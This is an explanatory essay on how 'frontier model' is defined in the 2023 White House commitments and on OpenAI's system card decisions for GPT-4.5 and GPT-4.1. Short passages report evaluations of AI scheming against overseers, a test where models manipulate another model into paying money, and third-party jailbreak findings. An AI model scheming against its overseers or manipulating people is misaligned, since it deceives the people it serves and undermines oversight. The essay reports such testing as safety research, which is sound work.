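# What "frontier model" means in disputes over AI safety documentation

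## System cards and the two meanings of "frontier" in the 2023 commitments

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable AI models of its day. Governments and developers use the term to pick out the models that need extra safety work, especially those that a developer should test for dangerous abilities and report on publicly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have been making promises about such models since 2023, but the promises define them differently. Some compare a new model with the same company's best earlier model, and others with the best model from any company. Some later laws instead set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The same release can be a frontier model under one definition and an ordinary product update under another, so people disagree about whether its developer owed the public a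 safety report.

### What a system card contains

That report is usually called a system card. The developer publishes it with a new model and describes the safety tests, their results and the safeguards. Some developers use the older term "model card". Researchers first proposed model cards in 2018, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), and Meta later argued for documenting whole systems, reasoning that risk depends on the data and the product around a model as well as on the model.

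*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the leading developers' documentation and found that its contents varied considerably. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by several outside organisations, assessments of biological risk, cybersecurity stress tests and checks for deception. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 was more detailed, and included studies of the model's internal workings and an assessment of its welfare. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 covered training data, architecture, sustainability and safety evaluations. Many cards are less thorough. Across 100 model cards, technical categories appeared in more than 90%, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half, so a published card may lack safety results.

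Readers of system cards include researchers, companies that must judge the risk of building a product on the model, and a small number of analysts who check each new card for changes. One such analyst's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* covers a card of more than 200 pages, in which Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from very low to low. Anthropic cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

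Whether a developer has to publish a system card for a given model depends on the scope clause, the sentence in a commitment or law that specifies which models it covers. A developer can publish nothing about a model outside that scope and still keep its commitment, however risky the model may be. Scope can matter legally even when the commitment is voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* noted that the 2023 commitments had no enforcement mechanism, but that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, might use its power against deceptive practices to pursue a company that broke them. Such a case would require a broken commitment, and silence about an out-of-scope model presumably does not break one.

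Companies can also change their promises. In July 2026, the reviewers behind an AI Safety Index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near stated danger thresholds (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Those pledges are separate from the promise to publish reports, but both are voluntary.

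### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight commitments under safety, security and trust. The companies meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody rescinded the commitments (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

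Commitment 6 is the one about reports. The companies promised to publish them for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, with dangerous capabilities among them so far as it can responsibly disclose them;
- significant limitations in performance that affect where people should use the model;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
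- the results of adversarial testing of its fitness for deployment.

The 2023 commitments use the term "transparency reports" and never "system card". The two kinds of document have much the same contents, and a system card is the obvious way to keep the promise, which has no deadline.

A company owes a report under this sentence only if a release is both significant and in scope. The White House did not define "significant". The commitment on red-teaming uses the phrase "all major public releases of new models within scope", and it is unclear whether the drafters meant something different by "major". A cheap model that millions of people use every day is significant by any ordinary standard, but it may well be out of scope if stronger models are already on the market, and then the company owes no report on it under commitment 6. Scope depends only on a model's power, not its price or number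 of users, and the White House did not say how to measure power either.

The scope clause applies "where commitments mention particular models". In practice, it covers the commitments on red-teaming, the security of model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), rewards for people who report flaws, watermarking and public reports. The commitments on information sharing and research into societal risks do not refer to the clause.

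A second group signed on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. (Apple joined in July 2024.) The text for this group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, repeats commitment 6 word for word but has a different scope clause.

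| | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Models in scope | Those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | Those overall more powerful than the company's own "current most advanced model" |
| Examples of the bar | GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan; for images, DALL-E 2 | None |
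| Reports promised | For new, significant public releases in scope | The same |

To be in scope under the July commitments, a model had to be more powerful than "any currently released models", so only the strongest text model and the strongest image model among the five examples set the threshold.

It seems safer to treat the July and September clauses as both applying, each to its own group of signatories, than to assume that the September clause replaced the July one for everybody. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" in September, which might suggest a replacement, but no sentence in the September text amends the July text. The copy of the commitments that OpenAI published on its website also has the July clause, which came up again in 2025 when the company released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

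### Developer reading, industry reading and fixed threshold

The clauses differ in their comparator, the model or set of models to which one compares a new model. On the *developer reading*, a frontier model is more capable than the same developer's best earlier model. The September clause uses this reading, which is also the "relative" meaning of "frontier". On the *industry reading*, a frontier model equals or exceeds the best model of any developer. The July clause is slightly stricter, since a model that only equals the best one is not "more powerful" than it. A *fixed threshold*, such as 10^26 operations of training compute or a named dangerous capability, has no comparator, so it does not change when other companies release new models.

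The industry reading is the "absolute" meaning because one bar applies to every company. The label is a little misleading, since this reading is also a comparison, and its bar moves whenever somebody releases a better model. In July 2023, Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that GPT-4 was the best general-purpose system of the day. In 2026, the analyst who reviewed Claude Fable 5.1 ranked that model first "by a healthy margin". On the industry reading, a model slightly better than GPT-4 would have been a frontier model in August 2023 but nowhere near the frontier in 2026.

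The July clause is more naturally read as setting a bar that rises as models improve, because "frontier" implies something that advances and the companies expected the commitments to last for an indefinite time in a fast-moving field. But "current" could mean current on the day the companies signed, and the list of named models lends that reading some support. Every model stronger than GPT-4 would then be permanently in scope, and the leading companies would have to report on most of the models they release today. The White House could have settled the matter by including a date, but did not.

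### What each clause requires of a leading and a trailing company

Suppose a single score could measure a model's overall power. The leading company's best model scores 100 and a trailing company's best model scores 70.

For the leading company, the two clauses cover nearly the same models, because its own best model is also the industry's best. If it released a model at 110 and a cheaper one at 90, both clauses would cover only the first.

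The two clauses have different results for the trailing company. A new model at 85 is the best it has made, so under the September clause it owes a report if the release is significant. Under the July clause it owes nothing until it passes 100, and that threshold rises as the leader improves. If the leader keeps improving, the trailing company could release better and better models for years and never owe a report under the July clause, as long as it stays in second place.

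Whether a company owes a report also depends on which commitments it signed. If Meta and Cohere both trailed the leader, and each released its best model yet with the same score of 85, Cohere would owe a report because it signed in September, while Meta, which signed in July, would not. The July group included the companies that Fist regarded as most able to build frontier systems, yet any of them that fell behind would have had the lighter duty.

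The July examples are *released* models, whereas the September clause compares a new model with the most advanced one the company has *produced*. Read literally, a September signatory with a model at 120 in its laboratory could release one at 110 that beat everything on the market, and the release would still be out of scope. This seems unintended and may just be loose drafting. The word "significant" also matters more under the September clause, because a modest update that edges past the company's previous best is in scope, and the developer can avoid writing a report only if the update isn't significant. Under the July wording, a model has to beat everything in the industry to be in scope, so it is unlikely to be an insignificant release.

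A scope clause sets a minimum, and companies can publish more, as Anthropic does. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model "does not advance our capability frontier", because the company's Opus and Mythos models were stronger. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it similarly wrote that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Neither release would fall under either 2023 clause, because Anthropic already had a stronger model in each case. Anthropic still published a card for each, although its own policies or later laws may have required that on other grounds.

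### Why the wording changed

The White House gave no reason for the new clause. Its September fact sheet does not mention scope, and describes the sixth promise as a commitment to report on the companies' "AI systems", without limiting it to the most powerful ones. Anyone who read only the fact sheet would have expected far more reports than the companies had agreed to write. On the day of the announcement, the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) described the new commitments as "mirroring" those of July.

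The closest thing to an explanation is a sentence the drafters added to the September preamble to recognise that AI actors' responsibilities depend on their roles, and that the priority of each risk depends on what a system can do. They made a few other similar changes. In July, for instance, the companies had promised to give significant attention in red-teaming to a list of dangers, from biological weapons to self-replication. In September the list applied only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

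The White House may have moved to the developer reading so that the new signatories would have something to do, though this is inference. The July clause would probably have required almost nothing of the second group. Fist had observed in July that the first seven signatories already included most of the organisations with the expertise and the supercomputers to build models at the frontier. Companies such as Adobe and Palantir were unlikely ever to make a model stronger than GPT-4, so a promise to report on such models would have committed them to little. Every company that makes models has a best one, so the developer reading would apply to all of them. This explanation fits the new preamble and the list of companies, but the companies might instead have asked for the change, or the drafters might have decided that "industry frontier" was too vague. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential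 Opacity* (2026) notes that officials and executives negotiated the White House commitments without public deliberation, which leaves outsiders with little evidence for checking any of these guesses.

If the inference is right, the change in the September text would show only that the industry reading did not suit those eight companies, not that the White House had come to think the developer reading better in general.

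### How people read the scope at the time

Several commentators read the July clause in much the same way. Fist noted that it excluded any system less capable than GPT-4 or equally capable, and apparently also narrow systems, meaning those without GPT-4's breadth of abilities. On that reading, Llama 2, which Meta had released the week before, would not require a report. Fist thought that frontier models were an important category to regulate, and that so many more organisations can build narrow systems that collecting promises from all the relevant ones would be nearly impossible.

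In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien took the clause as a definition of "frontier models" and called the explicit focus on them notable. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. That was a fair description in the summer of 2023, when the next generation meant the one that would beat GPT-4, but it is less helpful once there have been several generations and some companies are a generation behind. None of these commentators discussed the case of a company whose new model improves on its last one but still trails the frontier, so that the commitments don't cover it.

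The Press Herald opinion piece *Take no comfort in Big Tech's commitment to responsible AI* (2023) made the more general complaint that companies could interpret the commitments differently, and would be tempted to when compliance cost them money. A statement from Amazon, published by the Brennan Center (2025), gives a small hint of such differences. Amazon, a July signatory, reported red-teaming "our most advanced foundation models" in line with the commitments, which sounds more like the September comparator than the July one. However, this was a public relations statement describing Amazon's tests, and the company may not have been thinking about scope.

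### The study of 16 companies

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of whether the companies kept these promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, on what each had publicly disclosed by 31 December 2024. Two team members independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team then discussed the rest. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53% (54% in the abridged conference version).

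Seven of the indicators cover Commitment 6, on which the average score was 64%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all from the July group.

The study quotes both scope clauses, but Wang and colleagues did not use them to filter which models they scored. For indicators about a particular model, they scored each company on its flagship, defined as the model they judged most salient or capable. They chose flagships because the September clause refers to each company's "most advanced model" and the July clause names several companies' flagships. This is sensible for comparing companies, but it means that a low score on public reporting is not always a broken promise. Microsoft, for example, received no point for safety evaluations on its flagship, Phi-4. Microsoft signed in July, so strictly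 it owed a report on Phi-4 only if the model was more powerful than anything else on the market, and it almost certainly was not.

The scoring relied on a judgment about the frontier in one place. The scorers gave Palantir full marks for the security of its model weights because, to their knowledge, it "is not a frontier model developer". Adobe, Salesforce and Scale AI got no such allowance and scored zero. The paper is inconsistent about Palantir, however, and elsewhere lists it among the companies that scored zero on that commitment.

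Wang and colleagues scored each company on one flagship model, using o1 for OpenAI and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic. Commitment 6 applies to all significant releases in scope, and they acknowledge that other models may also have been in scope. Their scores don't measure whether the companies reported on those models, so a company could write an excellent report on its flagship and nothing on the rest without lowering its score.

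## The GPT-4.5 system card and its deleted sentence

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, known inside the company as Orion, on 27 February 2025. It was the largest model OpenAI had released. By the end of the day, OpenAI had published two versions of the system card, only one of which included a sentence saying that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model.

The deleted sentence opened the card's section on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. In the first version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (large language model). It said GPT-4.5 knew more about the world and wrote better than its predecessors, but had no "net-new frontier capabilities compared to previous reasoning releases". The model scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the Preparedness tests.

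The "reasoning releases" are models such as o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI trains to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's deep research system browses the web to answer research questions. GPT-4.5 answers straight away. It belongs to the older GPT line, which OpenAI improved mainly by training larger models on more data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned at the launch that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks".

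### The models OpenAI compared it with

Every model in that opening paragraph is OpenAI's own. Most of the card also compares GPT-4.5 with OpenAI's models, usually GPT-4o and o1, and for the hacking tests OpenAI named "previously released OpenAI models" as the comparison. OpenAI used the developer reading when it explained the label, and mentioned neither Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that same week, nor R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek already had on the market.

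A model that is weaker than o1 is also weaker than the best model in the industry, whichever that is, so OpenAI could call GPT-4.5 "not frontier" on either reading without testing another company's model. Its use of the phrase is therefore not evidence that it had considered the industry reading and rejected it.

OpenAI also used the word "frontier" loosely on the same day. Further down the card, it said one persuasion test measured how well "each frontier model" could manipulate another model, and GPT-4.5 was among the models tested. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement, called GPT-4.5 "a model at the frontier of what is possible in unsupervised learning", the method by which GPT models learn from large amounts of data without worked answers. This is compatible with the card's deleted sentence, since a model can be the best of its type without being the best overall.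 The announcement's claim that GPT-4.5 is "innately smarter" than o1 and o3-mini is harder to reconcile with that sentence.

Some readers took the label in the industry sense anyway. In the Fortune article *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, Kahn (2025) described frontier models as those at the leading edge of the technology, and treated the sentence as a sign of OpenAI's ambivalence about a model that already lagged behind its competitors.

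### The deletion

OpenAI removed the sentence within hours, on launch day. A TechCrunch article, which survives in a repost as Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 'Orion,' its largest AI model yet*, has an update stamped 2:40 pm Pacific time reporting that the new version of the card omitted the line. (TechCrunch quoted the line as "not a frontier AI model", but the original sentence did not include "AI".) Kahn's article, published that evening, also reports the deletion.

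Neither article mentions a replacement, such as a new label or a definition of "frontier". OpenAI had stopped saying that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, which is different from saying that it was one.

OpenAI gave no public reason for the change. Kahn wrote that the reasons were unclear, and the launch announcement does not mention the edit. The card's web page, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, has the introduction and the risk ratings but neither the frontier label nor a note that the text had changed. Without an explanation, the deletion is weak evidence for anything, and it doesn't show that OpenAI had changed its mind about what "frontier" means.

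### What the tests found

OpenAI published the results, so readers can check the case for the label. The results mostly support the claim that GPT-4.5 was not OpenAI's most capable model, with some real exceptions.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for seven days and saw some of OpenAI's internal results. It ran quick experiments on tasks that require a model to work on its own, including AI research tasks, using software it had tuned for o1. GPT-4.5 performed between GPT-4o and o1. METR estimated its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, at around 30 minutes. METR cautioned that testing a finished model allows only limited assurances about safety. Apollo Research, another outside tester, evaluated GPT-4.5 for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge, and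 placed it above GPT-4o and below o1.

OpenAI tested GPT-4.5's cybersecurity skills on more than 100 public hacking challenges, in which the model has to break into a system or crack a program to find a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts at each, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school challenges, 16% of the collegiate ones and 2% of the professional ones. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk Low.

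The other results are more mixed:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about people (PersonQA), accuracy | 0.78 | o1 0.55, GPT-4o 0.28 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 18% | o1 24%, deep research 28% |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 38% | Deep research 30 points higher |
| Tasks related to acquiring resources | 40% | Deep research 38 points higher |
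| Machine-learning competitions, at least a bronze medal | 11% | o1, o3-mini and deep research also 11% |
| Tacit knowledge about biological threats | 72% | Deep research also 72% |
| Tricking GPT-4o into saying a codeword | 72% | Deep research 24% |

The comparison with deep research best supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.5 trailed on "most" tests, since deep research outscored it on most of the biological, nuclear and programming tests. The results against o1 and o3-mini were more mixed. GPT-4.5 tied with both on the machine-learning competitions and on multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's job interviews, and it did slightly better than o1 on a set of paid freelance programming tasks.

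GPT-4.5 was also the best OpenAI model at some things. On PersonQA, it was far more accurate than o1 while hallucinating about as often (a rate of 0.19 against 0.20). It had the highest scores on persuasion, one of the risks OpenAI tracked under the Preparedness Framework. In one test, a model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment 57% of the time, more often than any other model, partly by asking for only two or three dollars, though deep research collected more money in total.

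Whether GPT-4.5 advanced OpenAI's own frontier depends on how one combines the test results. Averaging the programming and science scores would put it behind that frontier, while counting a record score on any tracked risk as an advance would put it ahead. OpenAI seems to have made an overall judgment, which is reasonable, and the term "net-new" suggests that a better score on an old ability was not enough. But OpenAI published no rule for making that judgment, and the 2023 White House clauses don't include one either.

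The card also reports a risk rating, which doesn't depend on the frontier label, so a developer can deny that a model is at the frontier and still rate its risks as more than minimal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews these results internally, rated GPT-4.5 Medium overall, with Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. The CBRN rating was Medium because GPT-4.5 could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat. Under the Framework as it then stood, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards, so GPT-4.5 had the highest rating that still allowed release.

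### Lambert's objection

The best-known objection to the label came from Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI institute Ai2. In *GPT-4.5*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, he pointed out that GPT-4.5 was the biggest model the public had ever been able to test, and concluded that it was a frontier model, though not an exciting release.

He wrote that the extra scale had produced no clear jump in the abilities people measure, and that GPT-4.5 ranked in the middle on most programming and technical tests against models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1. He did not argue that it was the most capable model, but he thought it was ahead of its time. Reasoning training works better on bigger models, so a very large model that looks ordinary at release could become the base for much stronger ones.

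OpenAI implicitly replied to this in the card by calling GPT-4.5 its largest model and denying that it was a frontier model in the same sentence. OpenAI's own test results support the distinction between size and capability quite strongly. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and the smaller o3-mini scored 87.3%. If a safety report is meant to tell the public what a new model can do, the model's test results matter more than its size.

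Lambert's point is stronger if the concern is what people could later get out of the model. OpenAI noted in the card that its Preparedness results were a lower bound, and that better prompting, further training or different supporting software might bring out more capability. A large model with unremarkable scores may have more left to bring out than a small one with the same scores. The card doesn't establish how much more, and OpenAI did not test a version of GPT-4.5 with reasoning training, so the worry is plausible but unconfirmed.

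Lambert and OpenAI disagree mostly about what to measure, since OpenAI looked at test scores and Lambert looked at scale. Choosing between the developer reading and the industry reading would not resolve this, because both readings require a measure to determine which model is ahead.

### "More than 10x" is not a compute figure

Using scale to judge whether GPT-4.5 is a frontier model requires knowing its training compute, which OpenAI did not disclose. OpenAI wrote in the card that the model improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x", which is easy to misread as ten times the training compute.

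Efficiency is the result a developer gets for each unit of computation. If OpenAI had made training ten times as efficient, it could have matched GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute, or spent the same amount and built something better, or spent ten times as much and gone further still. The total would be different in each case, and the efficiency figure would be the same. OpenAI did not even specify whether it meant efficiency in training the model or in running it. (Running it was certainly not cheap: OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o.)

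Several outside estimates of GPT-4.5's compute also arrive at a factor of ten, which adds to the confusion. Lambert guessed that the model had about five times GPT-4's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and twice its training data, which would multiply to ten times the compute. He warned that he had no released numbers to support this. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a newsletter article, also suggested "possibly 10x more" computation, but inferred it from a remark in the launch announcement that each new order of magnitude of compute brings new capabilities. Neither estimate is based on the efficiency claim or precise enough to show whether the model exceeds a legal threshold such as 10^26 operations.

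Developers can answer such a question without publishing an exact total. After Lambert published his article, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model. A similar statement from OpenAI about GPT-4.5 would have been more useful than the efficiency figure to anyone applying a fixed threshold.

### A full card all the same

OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was not at the frontier, but it still published a system card when it released the model. Lambert recalled that the card was the first material the public saw, ahead of the livestream and the official announcement. It covers refusals, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), false statements, bias, the work by METR and Apollo Research, the Preparedness tests and the safeguards. It is thorough compared with the cards that other companies were publishing.

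OpenAI did save effort on one kind of testing by reusing difficult test sets from earlier red-teaming of o3-mini and deep research instead of having people attack GPT-4.5 directly. It explained that these tests still gave a useful picture of current risks because models had not yet mastered them. It did not cite the frontier label as a reason.

In *On GPT-4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted OpenAI's conclusion that the model posed no significant new risks. His only objection, which he credited to the philosopher Toby Ord, was to the claim that OpenAI's largest model was not a frontier model. OpenAI had made safety commitments that applied only to frontier models, so if it could decide which models counted as frontier, it could also decide when those commitments applied, including for later models.

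Mowshowitz noted that the sentence was gone, but did not think that was enough. He wanted OpenAI to state officially that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, and to commit to automatically treating any future model as one if it used more compute than previous OpenAI models. Like the developer reading, his rule would compare a model with OpenAI's own earlier models, but it would use compute instead of test scores. It would leave OpenAI less discretion than an overall judgment of capability, though outsiders could check it only if OpenAI disclosed how much compute it had used. It would also miss a smaller model that was more capable than its predecessors, as o3-mini was on many of these tests.

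## Why OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1

On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano. It published no system card for any of them. Over the following month, OpenAI gave three different explanations, and it did not compare GPT-4.1 with the same thing in all of them.

### From the API to ChatGPT

OpenAI at first released GPT-4.1 only through its API, which developers use to build products on its models. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, lists dozens of scores for programming, following instructions and reading long documents. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* (2025) that he had looked for any discussion of the model's safety by OpenAI and found none.

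The next day a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would therefore not get a "separate system card", according to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely. Around noon that day, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. On 16 April it released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a joint system card.

GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT on 14 May, after developers had been building on it for 30 days. Paying subscribers could select it, and GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for all users, including those on the free plan, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025). On the same day, OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1.

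### The label on its own

The spokesperson did not say which models OpenAI had compared GPT-4.1 with, so the label could rest on either the developer reading or the industry reading. The spokesperson's reasoning also depends on OpenAI publishing system cards only for frontier models, which had not been its practice. In February, OpenAI had said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model but published a full card for it. It had also published cards for Sora, which generates video, and Operator, which uses a web browser for the user. Neither seems to be a frontier model if the test is general capability.

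The word "separate" left open the possibility that OpenAI would cover GPT-4.1 in another model's card. OpenAI had already published an addendum to the GPT-4o card when it added image generation to that model. GPT-4.1 was an obvious candidate for the same treatment, because OpenAI presented it throughout the announcement as an improvement on GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not publish an addendum for it.

### The answer to CyberScoop

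Later in April, the security company SplxAI reported that GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse than GPT-4o. CyberScoop covered the results in *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* and asked OpenAI to clarify its policy. A spokesperson pointed to two texts.

OpenAI's own copy of the July 2023 White House commitments limits its promises on red-teaming and public reports to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". "Frontier" here refers to the most powerful models in the industry, not just OpenAI's. CyberScoop mistook this limit for a statement about where OpenAI would spend its testing resources.

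This is OpenAI's strongest argument. OpenAI signed the July text, and GPT-4.1 was clearly not the most powerful model on the market. Obsolete wrote that many people considered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the most capable. On MultiChallenge, a test of using information from earlier in a conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.9 and GPT-4.1 scored 38.3. The White House commitments therefore didn't require a report on GPT-4.1. They almost certainly didn't require one on GPT-4.5 either, but OpenAI wrote one anyway, so it can't have been using the clause to decide which models needed reports.

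The other text was the new Preparedness Framework. The spokesperson cited a passage that covers any deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if OpenAI had not addressed its risks in an earlier safeguards report. This test uses a fixed threshold and does not compare models with each other.

The dates make this a weak explanation for a decision about GPT-4.1. CyberScoop described GPT-4.1 as the first model OpenAI had released since changing its testing policy, but OpenAI published the new Framework a day after the release. The web page for the o3 and o4-mini system card calls that launch the first under Version 2 (OpenAI, 2025), so GPT-4.1 came out under Version 1. In February, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* had told governments that scorecards under Version 1 let the company verify that safeguards "reduce risk to acceptable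 levels prior to any model release". OpenAI published no scorecard for GPT-4.1. It may well have completed one internally or worked from a draft of Version 2, but the spokesperson is not reported to have mentioned either.

The Framework passage is also about severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, but a system card covers much more. Even if OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 had no plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability threshold, that would explain leaving out only one part of a card.

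### Heidecke's comparison with o3

Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, gave the most specific explanation in May, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT. He wrote that GPT-4.1 adds no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as speech or video) or ways of interacting, and that it "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence".

The second half of that explanation uses the developer reading, since o3 is OpenAI's own model. The first half is about whether a release is new in kind, not how capable it is. That criterion explains the system cards for Sora, Operator and GPT-4o's image generation quite well, but not the one for GPT-4.5, which added no new modality and scored below o1 on most of OpenAI's Preparedness tests.

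| Explanation | What OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with | Meaning of "frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| Spokesperson to TechCrunch, 15 April | Not stated | Unclear |
| July 2023 clause, cited to CyberScoop | The best model of any company | Industry reading |
| New Framework, cited to CyberScoop | Stated capability thresholds | Fixed threshold |
| Heidecke, May | o3 | Developer reading, plus a check for new modalities |

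GPT-4.1 fell short on every row, so nobody had to choose between them. The choice would matter for an OpenAI model that beat o3 but trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model would get a card by Heidecke's reasoning, but OpenAI could decline to write one under the July clause. OpenAI switched from one comparator to the other within a few weeks without acknowledging the change.

### The best OpenAI model on 15 April

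OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1 and one day after it declined to publish the card. On 15 April nobody outside the company and its testers could have checked GPT-4.1 against o3, and the o3 card did not yet exist. The models available for a comparison were the ones in OpenAI's own launch tables. (Mowshowitz noticed that the charts left out every other company's models.)

| Test (% correct or completed) | GPT-4.1 | o1 | o3-mini | GPT-4.5 |
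|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1 | 74.3 | 87.3 | 36.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 69.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.2 | 91.8 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6 | 41.0 | 49.3 | 38.0 |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider, diff format) | 52.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 | 44.9 |
| Paid freelance programming (SWE-Lancer) | 35.1 | 32.1 | 18.0 | 37.3 |
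| Conversations with many turns (MultiChallenge) | 38.3 | 44.9 | 39.9 | 43.8 |

No OpenAI model was best at everything that day. The small reasoning model o3-mini led in mathematics and science, o1 led in general knowledge and long conversations, and GPT-4.5 earned the most on the freelance tasks. GPT-4.1 led this group only on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored more than five points above o3-mini.

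Even that lead probably disappears once deep research is included. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI had reported that deep research scored 30 points above GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which puts it at about 68%. The two sets of results seem comparable, since GPT-4.5 scored 38% in both.

Given the dates, Heidecke's conclusion still holds, but his comparison doesn't. Had he written that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o1 or o3-mini in intelligence, the claim would have been true on 14 April, and anyone could have checked it against OpenAI's own figures. As with GPT-4.5, though, the verdict depends on which abilities count as intelligence. GPT-4.1 could take in up to a million tokens (roughly, word fragments) at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI announced a state-of-the-art score of 72% on a test of understanding long videos.

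There are two reasonable defences of using o3 as the comparison. First, OpenAI must have had o3 in nearly finished form on 14 April, and the September 2023 White House clause, which OpenAI did not sign, would allow a comparison with an unreleased model. But outsiders would have had to take OpenAI's word for how good o3 was. Second, Heidecke was writing in May about GPT-4.1's launch in ChatGPT, when o3 and its system card were already public, so the comparison was up to date for that release. The public still could not have assessed the comparison in April.

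### What OpenAI had told governments

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that system cards are voluntary but that OpenAI had promised them to governments. Whether OpenAI broke that promise depends on what it promised, and the company's description of its practice changed over 18 months.

In October 2023, before the AI Safety Summit in the UK, OpenAI (2023) published an update on its progress with the White House commitments. It described publishing a system card "for new AI systems that we deploy" as a key part of its approach to accountability. That sentence doesn't limit the practice to frontier models. The examples were also broad, including a card for vision capabilities added to GPT-4, a model OpenAI had already documented.

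OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, from the same month, described frontier models as ones that will exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models", which sounds like the industry reading. OpenAI did not give that definition, or any other, in what it said about system cards.

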